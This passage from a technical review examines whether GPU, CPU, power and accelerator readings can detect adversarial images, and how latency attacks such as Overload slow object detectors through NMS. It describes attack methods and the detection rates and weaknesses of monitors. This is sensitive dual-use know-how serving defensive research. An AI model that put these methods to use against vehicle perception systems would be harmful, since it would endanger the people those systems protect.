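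The network classified clean images for about 15 seconds, paused for 2 seconds, classified images from one attack for 15 seconds, and returned to clean images before the next attack. The nvidia-smi tool printed about 33 lines of readings a second, or roughly 500 per 15-second block. Zoppi and Ceccarelli discarded the first and last 50 lines of each block to remove start and stop effects, which left about 12 seconds of data. They repeated the cycle 25 to 30 times and aimed for 800,000 lines per network, half of them from clean images.

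The tool offered about 100 readings, but most either never changed, as with memory use, or carried no useful information. Zoppi and Ceccarelli used 12 of them to train a supervised detector, which learns from data already labelled as clean or adversarial. They tried ten kinds of detector and chose a neural network, which did best in preliminary tests. Half of the data came from clean images and half from attacks, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

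Since each block contains only one type of image, the experiment tests whether a monitor can recognise a sustained attack. A GPU can process many images of this size in 30 ms, so a single adversarial image among clean ones would make up only a small part of any reading. Zoppi and Ceccarelli acknowledge that their setup would miss a few adversarial images scattered among many clean ones. They argue that the method could still work for a patch on a traffic sign, because a car's camera captures the patch in successive frames. They also point out that larger images take longer to process. At 10 to 30 images per second, each reading would cover at most one image.

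With all attacks pooled, the detector was more than 70% accurate on each of the four MNIST networks, and its best result was 81%. It did worse on the larger networks, with 67% on ResNet18 and 65% on DenseNet121, both trained on CIFAR-10.

Accuracy was higher when the detector had to recognise only one attack. It was above 80% in most MNIST cases and above 90% for four attacks in some of them. It also exceeded 90% on three of the CIFAR-10 networks for one version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools the network. But accuracy was below 60% for some combinations of network and attack.

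Zoppi and Ceccarelli scored the 12 readings by information gain, which is 0 for a reading unrelated to the label and 1 for a reading that determines it completely. Power draw scored highest, but all 12 scores were low.

### How pixel values can change the power draw

A GPU can draw very different amounts of power for the same calculation, depending on the numbers in it. In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022) multiplied 16,384 × 16,384 matrices on an A100, a data-centre GPU. When all the elements of a matrix had the same value, the card drew about 239 watts. With random values it drew about 398 watts, or 67% more, for the same number of operations. The researchers attribute the difference to switching energy, since repeating the same number flips few bits from one cycle to the next.

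The random matrices also ran about 4% slower, probably because the card was almost at its 400-watt design limit. Below that limit, the running time need not change. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a study by Gregersen and colleagues in which changing the matrix values altered an A100's power draw by nearly 40%. They used a matrix size that avoided regular throttling, and the average running time stayed the same to within microseconds. A power reading could therefore show a difference that a latency timer misses.

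This probably explains one of the clearest results from 2021, the very high accuracy on all-black and all-white images. Every pixel in such an image has the same value, so the first layers of the network repeat nearly the same multiplication across the whole image.

It may also explain why the detector did better on MNIST, although nobody has tested this. An MNIST image is a few pen strokes on a flat background, and many attacks add small variations to that background. In the experiments by Bhalachandra and colleagues, power rose quickly once more than about 6% of the matrix was random. The photos in CIFAR-10 and STL-10 already vary from pixel to pixel, so a small perturbation changes much less. Zoppi and Ceccarelli instead attribute the difference to the larger networks having more weights and extracting more features, making anomalies harder to see at the tool's slow sampling rate. If the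 flat background is the reason, MNIST is a poor guide to road images, which have texture or sensor noise almost everywhere.

### Failed attacks and blank images

Zoppi and Ceccarelli prepared two versions of the image set for each attack. One contained every image the attack produced, including those the network still classified correctly. The other contained only images that changed the network's answer to a wrong one, repeated as needed to fill the set. The detector was about equally accurate on both versions, and the difference for individual attacks was rarely more than 10 percentage points.

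Some of the attacks mostly failed. PGD and a similar attack called BIM left the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 networks close to normal.

Zoppi and Ceccarelli conclude that the GPU behaves differently during any attack, whether or not it succeeds. That would be useful, since a vehicle's operator would want to know about failed attacks too. However, the result gives little support to their hypothesis that changed neuron activations alter the load. A failed attack may shift some activations, but the signal should be weaker when the network still gives its usual answer. The black and white images also triggered the detector, although no one had designed them to fool the network in a particular way.

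A simpler explanation is that the detector responds to unusual images, or to some other difference between the blocks, rather than to attacks specifically. One way to check would be to add harmless random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbation to clean images. If the detector flagged these as often as the adversarial images, it would be responding to image statistics. Fog, fresh snow or a tunnel wall could then cause false alarms, because they can also make an image unusual.

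### One image at a time on a Jetson

Bouhlal and Brust used a Jetson AGX Orin developer kit and a network that finds ships in satellite photos. It performs segmentation, which means that it outputs a probability for each pixel, in this case the probability that the pixel belongs to a ship. (They describe a board with 12 processor cores and 64 GB of memory, but the sample log in their paper shows 6 cores and about 16 GB, so it may come from a different Jetson.)

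The researchers made 10,000 altered images with each of ten settings. Two settings, FGSM and PGD, use the network's gradients to find a harmful change. The other eight are ordinary image distortions: two strengths of random noise, and six settings of blur, salt-and-pepper noise (scattered black and white pixels) and colour inversion. FGSM, PGD and the two random-noise settings most resemble the attacks in other studies. The eight distortions are useful as the kind of control that the 2021 experiment lacked.

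Bouhlal and Brust started tegrastats immediately before the network processed each image and stopped it immediately afterwards. They calculated the mean and standard deviation of each reading, and the change in GPU load and GPU power from start to finish. They then trained a separate classifier for each setting on 14,000 images and tested it on 6,000, with roughly equal numbers of clean and altered images.

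They did the same with two other kinds of data. Model profiling covered the running time of the network's operations and statistics of its output probabilities. Image features included brightness, texture, frequency content and the error from recompressing the image as a JPEG.

The table gives each classifier's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random altered image above a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

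| Alteration | Hardware readings | Model profiling |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.493 | 0.710 |
| PGD | 0.489 | 0.889 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise, heavy | 0.501 | 0.891 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise, light | 0.490 | 0.587 |
| Random noise, strong | 0.492 | 0.654 |
| Random noise, weak | 0.507 | 0.530 |
| Blur, strong | 0.484 | 0.568 |
| Blur, mild | 0.500 | 0.530 |
| Colour inversion, full | 0.491 | 0.528 |
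| Colour inversion, half | 0.487 | 0.521 |

The hardware readings gave no usable signal for any alteration. Under FGSM, for example, the hardware classifier missed 1,570 altered images and raised 1,458 false alarms, about half of each group. With about 3,000 clean and 3,000 altered test images, chance typically moves an AUC by up to 0.015 in either direction, so the results rule out all but a very weak signal in these readings.

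Classifiers using image features reached an AUC of 1.000 in every setting. For FGSM, the classifier missed 6 altered images and raised 14 false alarms. These results somewhat overstate how well detection would work in practice, because each classifier was trained on the same alteration at the same strength, and a real attacker may use another. Still, the same 10,000 images per setting contained plenty of evidence of the alteration, and almost none of it appeared in the hardware readings.

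The apparent success of performance monitoring in the profiling results came mainly from the output probabilities. Bouhlal and Brust found that running times were less informative than these probabilities for FGSM, PGD and heavy salt-and-pepper noise. For blur and colour inversion, the classifier's AUC was at most 0.57 even with the running times included, which gives a rough upper limit for what timing can add. This is the closest test so far of whether ready-made images change inference latency in a network with fixed layers, and it gives little reason to think they do. A monitor that reads the output probabilities also needs access to the network, which hardware monitoring was supposed to avoid.

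### Background activity, weak effects and slow sensors

Bouhlal and Brust offer two explanations for the hardware result. One is that tegrastats measures the whole device, so the readings include the operating system's background processes as well as the network. The other is that small changes to an image cause only marginal changes in the hardware, which normal fluctuations hide.

The second explanation fits the fixed operation count. The first is a less convincing reason for the difference from 2021, because Zoppi and Ceccarelli also used readings for the whole GPU. It applies better to power, which was the most informative reading on the workstation card. According to *PolyThrottle* (2023), a study of energy-efficient neural networks on small devices, the Jetson Orin can measure GPU power only together with the power of other parts of the chip.

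The Jetson's power sensor is also slow. *PowerSensor3* (van der Vlugt, Oostrum and colleagues, 2025) gives its time resolution on the AGX Orin as about 0.1 seconds. Tegrastats can print a line every 10 ms, but roughly ten lines in a row may then contain the same power value. If the network takes less than 0.1 seconds per image, the log may have no power value that covers only one image.

Shalavi, Khoshsirat and colleagues compared the built-in power sensors on NVIDIA Jetson boards with an oscilloscope in *Accurate Calibration of Power Measurements from Internal Power Sensors on NVIDIA Jetson* (2023). On the AGX Orin, true power was about 1.02 times the reading plus 3.1 watts. This calibration error affects clean and altered images equally, so it would not hide a difference between them. However, Shalavi and colleagues note that built-in sensors typically report averages and miss short peaks.

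The pause between images may also be a problem. Bouhlal and Brust waited a few seconds after each image for the log to be complete. The GPU was probably idle during this time, so each measurement may have captured the GPU leaving its idle state as well as processing the image. In a vehicle the GPU runs continuously, so the readings would be different.

### Many images per reading

Both results could be correct, because averaging over a long block of tiny images can reveal an effect that is too small to detect in one image. Suppose, for illustration, that power varies between images with a standard deviation of 5 watts, and that an attack raises it by 0.2 watts on average. For single images, the AUC is 0.51, which the Jetson experiment could not have distinguished from guessing. If each reading averages 400 independent images, the standard deviation falls to 0.25 watts and the AUC rises to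 about 0.71.

This would also fit the better results on MNIST, since a GPU processes more images per reading when the network and the images are small.

Averaging over many frames would help much less in a vehicle. At 30 frames per second, 400 frames take more than 13 seconds, and a car may pass a patch on a road sign well before that. Successive frames also show almost the same scene, so their variations do not cancel out the way those of independent images do. The larger images that Zoppi and Ceccarelli mention, which take longer to process, would make it easier to match a reading to a frame, but each reading would then average fewer frames.

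### Shuffled lines from the same blocks

The detectors may have achieved the 2021 accuracies by recognising 15-second blocks they had seen in training. Zoppi and Ceccarelli shuffled all the lines before dividing them into 50% for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing, so lines from the same block ended up in both the training and the test data. Each block has its own temperature, clock speed and typical power draw, and all its lines have the same label. A detector that learns to recognise a block can therefore label its lines correctly without detecting any effect of adversarial images.

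Neighbouring lines may even contain the same measurement. In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) tested the power readings of more than 70 NVIDIA cards. They found that on Turing cards, which include the Quadro RTX 5000, the reading updates only every 100 ms and averages the past 100 ms. Zoppi and Ceccarelli's tool printed a line every 30 ms, so three or four lines in a row would repeat one power value. If three lines share a value and one of them is in the test data, there is a 75% chance that at least one of the other two is in the training data.

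The higher accuracy for individual attacks also fits this explanation. By a rough count, the lines for one attack came from about 30 blocks, while the clean comparison lines were randomly sampled from about 1,000 blocks. After the split, each attack line in the test set had around 200 training lines from its own block, while each clean test line had only about six. A classifier could therefore score well by memorising the conditions in the 30 attack blocks.

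The round-robin order has the reverse effect. On the Jetson, the measurement taken closest in time to that of an altered image was usually of its clean version or another altered version, under nearly the same conditions. Each classifier distinguished one alteration from clean images, so one that only memorised the conditions would tend to give the wrong label. This may be why seven of the ten hardware AUCs are slightly below 0.5, though it could also be chance.

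All of this is inferred from the published procedures. Recognition of remembered blocks cannot explain everything, because accuracy varied a lot between attacks even though the procedure was the same for each. Black and white images were particularly easy to distinguish, and power measurements on other cards suggest a real physical cause for this. The 2021 accuracies probably reflect both a real effect of pixel values and some recognition of blocks, in unknown proportions.

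A better split could separate the two by training the detector on some blocks and testing it only on entirely new ones, preferably from another day. A second check, which needs no adversarial images, would label half of the clean blocks "attack" at random, shuffle the lines and train the detector as before. Accuracy clearly above 50% would show how much the detector gains from recognising blocks. Zoppi and Ceccarelli published about 10 GB of GPU logs, so this may be possible without repeating the experiment.

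### Other evidence

A third experiment supports the negative result. In the master's thesis *A System for the Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision*, Reynolds (2023) started from the same hypothesis as Zoppi and Ceccarelli. She measured CPU and GPU activity and throughput, and found that these readings did not reflect the presence of adversarial input.

None of these experiments tested a complete driving pipeline. The Jetson experiment comes closest in hardware, but its segmentation network produces no candidate boxes and needs no NMS or tracking, so its result does not apply to the stages whose workload depends on the image. For the network itself, ordinary GPU counters currently look like a poor way to detect ready-made adversarial images. Even the 2021 accuracies come from data in which half the lines were attacks. Almost every frame in normal driving is clean, so false alarms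 would quickly outnumber real ones.

Bouhlal and Brust suggest tools that isolate the network's own hardware activity, and Zoppi and Ceccarelli hoped for faster and more detailed GPU probes. But Zoppi and Ceccarelli also worked with Puccetti and others on a detector that uses the network's internal activations, described in *Detection of Adversarial Attacks by Observing Deep Features with Structured Data Algorithms* (2023). Such a detector measures the changed activations directly instead of looking for their effect on the GPU, but it needs access to the network.

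## Finer measurements: processor event counters, power traces and accelerator counters

Nvidia-smi and tegrastats gave weak signals or none for ready-made adversarial images, but both tools take slow readings of the whole chip. Researchers have also looked for a signal with finer instruments, including event counters inside the processor, probes that record the power supply or the chip's electromagnetic field, and extra circuits in the accelerator that runs the network.

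Finer measurements do seem to distinguish adversarial inputs, at least on small chips. The highest detection rate, above 99.9%, comes from microcontrollers running small networks, although the published formula does not fit the result. The monitors designed for larger accelerators mostly measure the network's activations, not the hardware, and the one with the clearest error rates misses more than 80% of adversarial images.

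### How changed activations could reach the hardware

An adversarial image has to change some of the network's internal values, or the output would stay the same. In *Ptolemy*, Gan, Qiu and colleagues (2020) marked the neurons that contributed most to the output for each image, then merged the marks from many correctly classified images into one path per class. In the image classifier AlexNet, the paths of ten randomly chosen classes were only 36% similar on average. A stop sign that the network misreads as a yield sign therefore tends to use different neurons from a real yield sign.

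Whether this affects the hardware depends on how the program handles the values. In a dense layer, the processor reads the same weights from the same addresses in the same order for every image. The number of cache misses, which occur when data are not in the small, fast memory next to the processor, should therefore not depend on the image unless the program treats some values differently from others.

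Skipping zeros is one such case. Networks usually set negative values to zero between layers, so many activations are zero. Suppose a program stores 1,000 four-byte weights for each activation and skips all of them when the activation is zero. Each skip avoids loading 4,000 bytes, or about 63 cache lines of 64 bytes. If an altered image produces 20 more zeros, the program loads about 1,250 fewer lines.

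Processors also count the branches they predict wrongly. A program may use a conditional branch to set a negative value to zero or to find the largest value in a group. An altered image can change the order of positive and negative values, which can change the number of wrong predictions even if the number of branches stays the same. But compilers often replace such a branch with an instruction that picks the larger of two numbers, which leaves no prediction to count. The size of any effect can therefore depend on the software library as much as on the attack.

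Power draw varies with the data even when the hardware treats all values the same way, because different numbers flip different bits in the circuits. This variation is easiest to record on a small processor that does about one multiplication at a time. A GPU does thousands at once, and a measurement on its supply line captures only their combined power draw.

### Cache misses and branches on the CPU

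Most processors have hardware performance counters, which, according to Polychronou, Thevenon and colleagues, measure events related to hardware components. The researchers focus on attacks on the processor itself, such as Spectre and Rowhammer, but the same counters can run while a neural network processes an image.

Derasari, Koppineedi and Venkataramani (2020), in *Can Hardware Performance Counters Detect Adversarial Inputs?*, found no reliable pattern in the counters. According to Bouhlal and Brust's summary, the study used FGSM, a single-step gradient attack, at a strength of 0.01. Some counters shifted by 1%, but not consistently.

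*AdvHunter* (2024), by Alam and Maniatakos, reports the opposite result. Their detector models normal counter readings as a combination of bell curves (a Gaussian mixture model) and needs only the predicted label from the network. Bouhlal and Brust give its best accuracy as 99.25%, using cache misses.

Several differences could explain the disagreement:

- **Strength of the attack.** On the usual scale, 0.01 changes each pixel by at most about 2.5 of 255 brightness levels, which is a weak attack. The AdvHunter experiments covered several kinds of perturbation.
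- **Use of the predicted label.** A detector that knows the label can compare an image with clean images of the same class. Otherwise the normal differences between, say, cats and lorries may hide the effect of the attack.
- **Averaging.** A researcher can run the same image many times and average the counts, which can reveal a 1% shift that a single run would hide. A vehicle processes each frame once.
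- **Choice of counter and threshold.** The 99.25% is the best result for one type of event. Picking the best combination after seeing the results makes a detector look better than it would be on new data.

Differences in image file size, which are unrelated to the network, could also affect the counts. Adversarial noise makes an image harder to compress, so its file is usually larger. If the counters are already running while the program loads and decodes the file, their counts will include the extra work. A detector could then be very accurate in an experiment but useless on frames that arrive directly from a camera.

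The AdvHunter result probably shows that cache misses can contain a signal under favourable conditions. It is weaker evidence that one reading per frame would be enough, and the 1% shifts in the earlier study suggest that the signal can be very small. Settling the question would require running both methods on the same network and images, with harmless noise as a control and events counted once per image.

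### Power traces from a microcontroller

EMShepherd, a detector that Ding, Gongye and colleagues published in 2023, used a physical probe to record electromagnetic traces from an accelerator built on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure. An auxiliary classifier then used the traces to detect adversarial inputs. Paul and Zuzak (2026) report in *AdvScan* that EMShepherd detected over 90% of attacks but took 169 milliseconds, or about five camera frames.

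Paul and Zuzak measured power instead. They used two microcontrollers, small chips used in sensors and household devices, and ran networks that recognise handwritten digits, small photos or spoken words. They put a 10-ohm resistor in the supply line and recorded the voltage across it while the chip computed the network's final layer.

Before deployment, the method collects about 100 recordings of clean inputs for each class and filters them to a narrow band around 26.25 MHz, the chip's operating frequency. It uses one recording as the template for the class and correlates the others with it to measure how much clean inputs normally vary. At run time, the monitor makes one recording, filters it and correlates it with the template of the predicted class. It raises an alarm if the correlation is too far from normal.

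The monitor therefore needs no adversarial examples for training, unlike the supervised detectors from the earlier experiments.

Paul and Zuzak tested it with FGSM, PGD and three versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack, each at several strengths. It misclassified 40 of 318,400 clean and adversarial inputs, and all 40 were missed attacks. In a separate comparison of layers, the final layer gave the clearest signal and early layers gave little.

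These results were measured on real chips and are by far the strongest for any physical reading. But Paul and Zuzak do not say how many of the 318,400 inputs were clean, so readers cannot calculate an upper limit on the false-alarm rate from "no false alarms".

The statistical test is a bigger problem. The published formula is

t = (x̄ − μ₀) / (s / √n),

where x̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the clean correlations, n is their number and μ₀ is, in this use, the correlation of the new input. Dividing s by √n is right for judging an average, but the monitor has only a single new value. With n = 100 and the paper's threshold of p = 0.00001, the formula would flag any input more than about 0.47 standard deviations from the mean. If the correlations follow a normal distribution, as Paul and Zuzak argue, that is about 64% of clean inputs.

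A monitor that used this formula would have raised false alarms in a test of any meaningful size. The actual program most likely compared each value with the spread of individual recordings, which would give about one false alarm per 100,000 clean inputs. That rate would fit the results, but the paper describes a different comparison.

The external converter takes 5,000 samples in 48 microseconds, and the filter keeps a band 20 kHz wide, which is about the smallest frequency difference that such a short recording can resolve. The filtered recording is therefore close to a single tone. Correlation does not depend on the tone's strength, so the detector may respond mainly to small shifts in timing, which could come from the activations or from the measurement.

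Paul and Zuzak tried to test the physical explanation directly. They took images of the digit 0 that an attack had made the network misread as 6, and scored each one on activations and on power. Both scores were high for the attacked images and low for clean zeros. But the activation score measured distance from a normal 0, and a genuine 6 would also be far from that. The power score is more informative because it compared the attacked images with the template for 6, and it suggests that a false 6 does not have the power trace of a real one.

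Paul and Zuzak do not describe the order in which they recorded clean and adversarial inputs, so temperature drift could have contributed to the separation, as it could in the workstation GPU experiment. The monitor would also flag a failing chip or an updated network, and they recommend repeating the calibration from time to time.

They also tested an attacker who knows the threshold and weakens the perturbation until the alarm stops. In all 500 runs for each attack, the network was classifying the image correctly again by the time the alarm stopped. But this attacker only reduced the perturbation's strength, and did not search for an image that fools the network while producing a normal power trace.

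### From a microcontroller to a larger chip

Paul and Zuzak mention a driver-assistance camera as a possible use, since a manufacturer may buy its network as a sealed product. Their set-up would need many changes to work in a vehicle. A 10-ohm resistor drops 10 volts for every ampere, which is tolerable for a microcontroller that draws a few hundredths of an ampere but not for a vehicle's GPU. A much lower resistance would work but would produce a much smaller signal. The Jetson's own power sensor can't replace the external measurement, because its time resolution of about 0.1 seconds is some 2,000 times the length of one external recording.

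Recording the electromagnetic field avoids the resistor but requires high-performance equipment. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026), researchers tried to find out what a language model on a small device was processing. They used an oscilloscope with 4 GHz bandwidth and a signal from the device that marked when the relevant layer was running. A 22.5-millisecond window produced about 11 million samples, or roughly 500 million per second.

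They collected 120,750 such traces for 50 sensitive words, such as the names of diseases, and confirmed that the traces leak information. So data-dependent signals are not limited to microcontrollers. But recognising one of 50 known words with laboratory equipment is easier in some ways than noticing a slight change in an arbitrary road scene. A monitor in a car would also have to process this large volume of samples continuously while other programs run on the same chip.

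### Activation statistics inside the accelerator

A chip designer can avoid the noise by adding circuits to the accelerator that measure the network's values directly, such as the share of zeros in a layer. These circuits are often called hardware monitors, but the share of zeros is part of the computation itself, so ordinary software could calculate it on any computer. Cache misses and power also depend on the chip that runs the computation.

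The detector by Gan and colleagues, which belongs to this group, compares the neurons that an input activates with those that inputs of the predicted class usually activate. In software, this adds 15 times the normal running time on AlexNet and 51 times on ResNet50, a larger classifier. Changes to the accelerator and a special compiler cut the overhead to as little as 2%. The method needs access to the network's intermediate sums, which a monitor outside the network does not have.

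A 2025 design called SAMURAI adds a block of counters, the AI Performance Counter, to the accelerator. According to Bouhlal and Brust, the counters track the number of zeros and arithmetic operations, the average, lowest and highest activations, entropy and throughput, and a real-time analysis looks for anomalies. They put its accuracy at up to 98% for DeepFool, an attack that searches for a very small change that alters the label.

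Throughput is the clearest hardware reading among these counters. A dense network has a fixed operation count, so most of the useful information probably comes from the activations. The accuracy is also hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate. If half of the test images were adversarial, 98% accuracy could mean that the detector caught every attack but flagged 4% of clean images, which is far too many for a vehicle.

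Sateesan and Dushku (2026), in *TERMon*, give these figures separately, and they are much less encouraging. They designed their monitor mainly to detect corrupted weights, for example after a memory fault flips some bits. It checks eight numbers for each image:

- the average and the standard deviation of the input;
- the average activation and share of zeros after the first layer, and the highest activation in a later layer;
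- the highest output probability, its lead over the second highest, and the entropy of the output.

For each predicted class, the monitor stores the normal range of each of the eight numbers. It flags an image if any number is outside its range. Sateesan and Dushku set the ranges using 50,000 clean images from CIFAR-10, the collection of small photos from the earlier GPU experiment, so that the monitor would flag about 1% of clean images.

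They then attacked 4,000 test images with FGSM and PGD and kept those that fooled the network:

| Input | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Clean images | 1.03% |
| Successful FGSM attacks | 1.3% |
| Successful PGD attacks | 16.1% |
| Images with severe artificial fog | 15.3% |
| Images with severely altered contrast | 76.2% |
| Clean images, network with harmful bit flips | 66.5–100% |

The monitor detects the harmful bit flips it was built to catch, because they tend to produce extremely large activations. Harmless flips leave the alarm rate near 1%. Adversarial images mostly stay within the normal ranges, so the monitor barely detects FGSM and flags PGD about as often as it flags fog.

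When Sateesan and Dushku replaced the ranges for each class with one set of ranges for all images, detection of PGD fell from 16.1% to 4.1%. Knowing the predicted label can therefore make a large difference, which may be part of AdvHunter's advantage and help explain the disagreement about cache misses. Sateesan and Dushku used a small network and few features, so other activation statistics could do better. Gan and colleagues use far more detailed ones.

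An overall score such as the AUC can be misleading. Sateesan and Dushku used the output entropy alone to separate CIFAR-10 images from photos of house numbers, which the network had not learned to recognise. The AUC was 0.836, but at a 1% false-alarm rate the entropy caught only 2.8% of the house numbers. The AUC of 0.889 that Bouhlal and Brust obtained for PGD, mainly from output probabilities, may also correspond to a low detection rate when false alarms have to be rare.

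Repeated observations could help detect an attack that lasts for several frames. Sateesan and Dushku raise an alarm for bit flips when at least two of three successive images are flagged, but they treat an adversarial image as a single event. If the two-of-three rule were applied to PGD images and flags were independent, about 7% of three-frame windows would trigger an alarm, compared with 0.03% of clean windows. A sticker on a sign would give the monitor several chances to detect it, but the frames are so similar that a monitor that misses it once will probably miss it again.

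### Access and cost

The detectors differ a great deal in what a vehicle manufacturer would have to install:

| Detector | Reading | Access needed | Added time or hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AdvHunter* | CPU events | Permission to read the counters | No new hardware |
| EMShepherd | Electromagnetic field | Probe near the chip | 169 ms to detect an attack |
| AdvScan | Power | Resistor in the supply line | About 1.6 ms per input if the chip analyses its own trace |
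| Ptolemy | Activations | Modified accelerator and compiler | At least 2% more running time |
| SAMURAI | Mostly activations | Accelerator with new counters | Extra chip area |
| TERMon | Input, activations and output | Values from inside the network | 3,733 logic cells and an estimated 151 mW |

AdvScan's delay depends heavily on where the analysis runs. If a second chip does it, the total rises to about 13 ms over a fast connection and 871 ms over a slow one. Paul and Zuzak calculated these transfer times rather than measuring them. In their faster option, the microcontroller records its own power, but recording a 26.25 MHz signal directly takes more than 52 million samples per second, and the built-in converters manage about 5 million. The accuracy figures do not separate the two arrangements, so it is unclear whether the on-chip version detects as well as the external one.

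The hardware part of TERMon takes up about 7% of the logic on an inexpensive FPGA board. It decides within two clock cycles, or roughly 15 nanoseconds, but that time covers only the comparison with the stored ranges. In the prototype, an ordinary ARM processor ran the network and calculated the eight numbers in software.

Of the fine-grained hardware readings in the table, only CPU counters are likely to be available on a current vehicle computer without new parts. A monitor that watches other programs usually still needs administrator rights or a change to the operating system's settings to read them. Botacin (2024), in *An evaluation framework and methodology to streamline Hardware Performance Counters*, notes that processors have only a limited number of these counters and that experiments with them have to run directly on the machine. Running directly on the machine could be difficult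 in a vehicle where several virtual machines share one chip.

The main obstacle is that the network runs on the GPU in a Jetson or similar computer, so CPU counters such as cache misses provide little information about the network's activations. GPUs also have event counters, which developers read with profiling tools, but we can't infer how well those would work from the accuracy of AdvHunter or AdvScan. A manufacturer that controls the perception software could calculate statistics like TERMon's today, without a new chip.

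## Bench tests of inputs built to slow object detection

A ready-made image cannot add operations to a fixed sequence of layers, which is probably why GPU readings revealed so little in the earlier experiments. The workload of NMS, however, depends on how many candidate boxes the detector produces, and attackers have designed images to overload it. On the older detector YOLOv5s, such an image makes each frame take about 4 to 14 times as long to process, which a timer would easily show. Newer detectors slow down much less. If a detector does not use NMS, the tracker does the extra work, often on the CPU, so GPU readings may not show it.

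### How the work in NMS grows

According to *Source code for torchvision.ops.boxes*, the NMS function in torchvision, PyTorch's library for image tasks, removes every box whose overlap with a higher-scoring box exceeds a threshold. It measures overlap as intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If one of two 100 × 100 pixel boxes lies 20 pixels to the right of the other, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. With a threshold of 0.45, NMS would remove the box with the lower score.

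Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Overload*, divide NMS into four steps. For C candidate boxes, these are:

1. Delete boxes with low scores. This takes time proportional to C.
2. Sort the remaining boxes by score, which takes time proportional to C log C.
3. Calculate the IoU of every pair, which takes time proportional to C².
4. Go down the list from the highest score, keep each box that is still there, and delete the lower-scoring boxes that overlap it too much. This also takes time proportional to C² at worst.

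A frame with C candidate boxes has C(C − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 boxes give 4,950 pairs and 20,000 give about 200 million. The running time grows by less than this 40,000-fold increase, because fixed overheads such as launching GPU kernels take up most of the time when there are few boxes. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the NMS time as constant up to a number of boxes that depends on the GPU, and as proportional to C² above it.

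They checked this on a Jetson NX with artificial boxes. In the best case, all the boxes were identical, so the first round of deletions removed all but one. In the worst case, NMS could delete nothing. The worst case took only about twice as long as the best, regardless of the number of boxes, while adding more boxes increased the time up to 20-fold. An attacker therefore gains much more from adding candidate boxes than from making sure they survive NMS.

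In practice, processing time grows only roughly with the square of the number of candidate boxes. The survey by Gu and colleagues includes results for Groundswell, a 2026 attack on YOLOv5s. A clean frame had 101 candidate boxes and took 15.2 ms. The attack's stealthier setting produced 13,000 boxes and took 24.0 ms, and its most aggressive setting produced about 19,000 and took 41.4 ms. The added time tripled between the two settings, from 8.8 to 26.2 ms, whereas quadratic growth would have little more than doubled it. The two settings place the boxes differently, which may explain some of the gap. The aggressive setting also preserved only 18% of the original detections, compared with 64% for the stealthier one.

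### Attacks from 2019 to 2024

These results are mostly of historical interest because they concern older networks. In 2021, Shumailov and colleagues introduced sponge examples, inputs that maximise a network's energy use and running time. According to Gu and colleagues, sponge examples often increased both measures about 30-fold on language models, mainly because the models had to process and generate more tokens. One cloud translation service took 6 seconds to respond instead of 1 ms. The effect on image classifiers was small, as one would expect from networks with a fixed operation count. A later study measured at most about 3% more energy use and could not reproduce the original results.

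*Daedalus* (2019) exploited non-maximum suppression (NMS) to fill the output with false objects, not to cause delay. It shrinks the candidate boxes until they overlap too little for NMS to delete them. *Phantom Sponges* (2023) used the same idea to slow detection. Its universal perturbation raises the scores of thousands of phantom boxes and reduces their overlap, and is designed to preserve the detections of real objects.

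Overload simplified this by dropping the overlap terms and only raising the scores, since the number of surviving boxes changes the time by a factor of two at most. The attack then needed less computation because it no longer calculated gradients for every pair of boxes. Chen and colleagues also divided the image into a grid and directed the perturbation towards cells with few objects, where there was still room for phantoms.

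In a test of the attack on 1,000 everyday photos, YOLOv5s running on a Jetson NX typically took 16.4 ms for a clean image and about 13 times as long for an attacked one. For over 90% of the images, the attack produced more than 20,000 phantom objects, close to the detector's maximum of 25,200 for 640 × 640 pixel images.

### Delays on Jetson boards and desktop cards

In *Can't Slow Me Down*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured Overload on several computers to test their defence, Underload. The table gives the time per image in milliseconds. The networks ran in TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for speeding up trained networks.

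| Computer | YOLOv5s, clean | YOLOv5s, attacked | YOLOv8s, clean | YOLOv8s, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Xavier NX | 30.8 | 418.5 | 42.2 | 45.7 |
| Jetson Orin NX | 19.2 | 87.7 | 18.2 | 21.7 |
| 1650 Ti laptop | 14.1 | 64.9 | 13.8 | 16.0 |
| Desktop with 4070 Ti Super | 6.3 | 28.6 | 2.9 | 4.0 |

When the attack targets YOLOv5s, the Orin NX drops to about 11 frames per second and the Xavier NX to about 2.4. The desktop card still meets the 33.3 ms deadline for each frame, but its time per frame increases 4.5-fold, so a timer could detect the attack before the card misses a deadline.

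TensorRT speeds up the clean runs but barely reduces the delay the attack adds. On the Orin NX, the attack adds 68.5 ms with TensorRT and 70.5 ms with ONNX, a common format for moving networks between frameworks. The delays are similar because Wang and colleagues converted only the network to TensorRT and left NMS unchanged. A timer around the TensorRT part alone would therefore have shown almost no change during the attack.

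The attack adds only 3.5 ms to YOLOv8s, a newer detector, on either Jetson board, partly because YOLOv8s produces fewer boxes. Gu and colleagues give the maximum as about 8,000 for YOLOv8 and 25,000 for YOLOv5, so NMS has at most a tenth as many pairs to compare. But the added time is about 20 times smaller than for YOLOv5 on the Orin NX and over 100 times smaller on the Xavier NX, so the attack probably also produced far fewer boxes than YOLOv8s's maximum.

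Overload slowed YOLOv8s only slightly, from 18.2 to 21.7 ms, but it reduced the detector's accuracy on a standard collection of photos from 82.5 to 7.7 on a scale of 0 to 100. On this detector, the attack mainly causes mispredictions. A monitor would have to recognise the small rise in latency, which other programs on the computer could also cause.

These perturbations are also strong. Wang and colleagues limited the total change to the image (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes) to 70. If the images had the usual 640 × 640 pixels with values from 0 to 1, this limit allows an average change of about 16 out of 255 brightness levels. With a limit of 10 or 20, the attack had little effect on accuracy because it could not push background regions over the threshold for counting as an object. A weaker perturbation would presumably also cause less delay.

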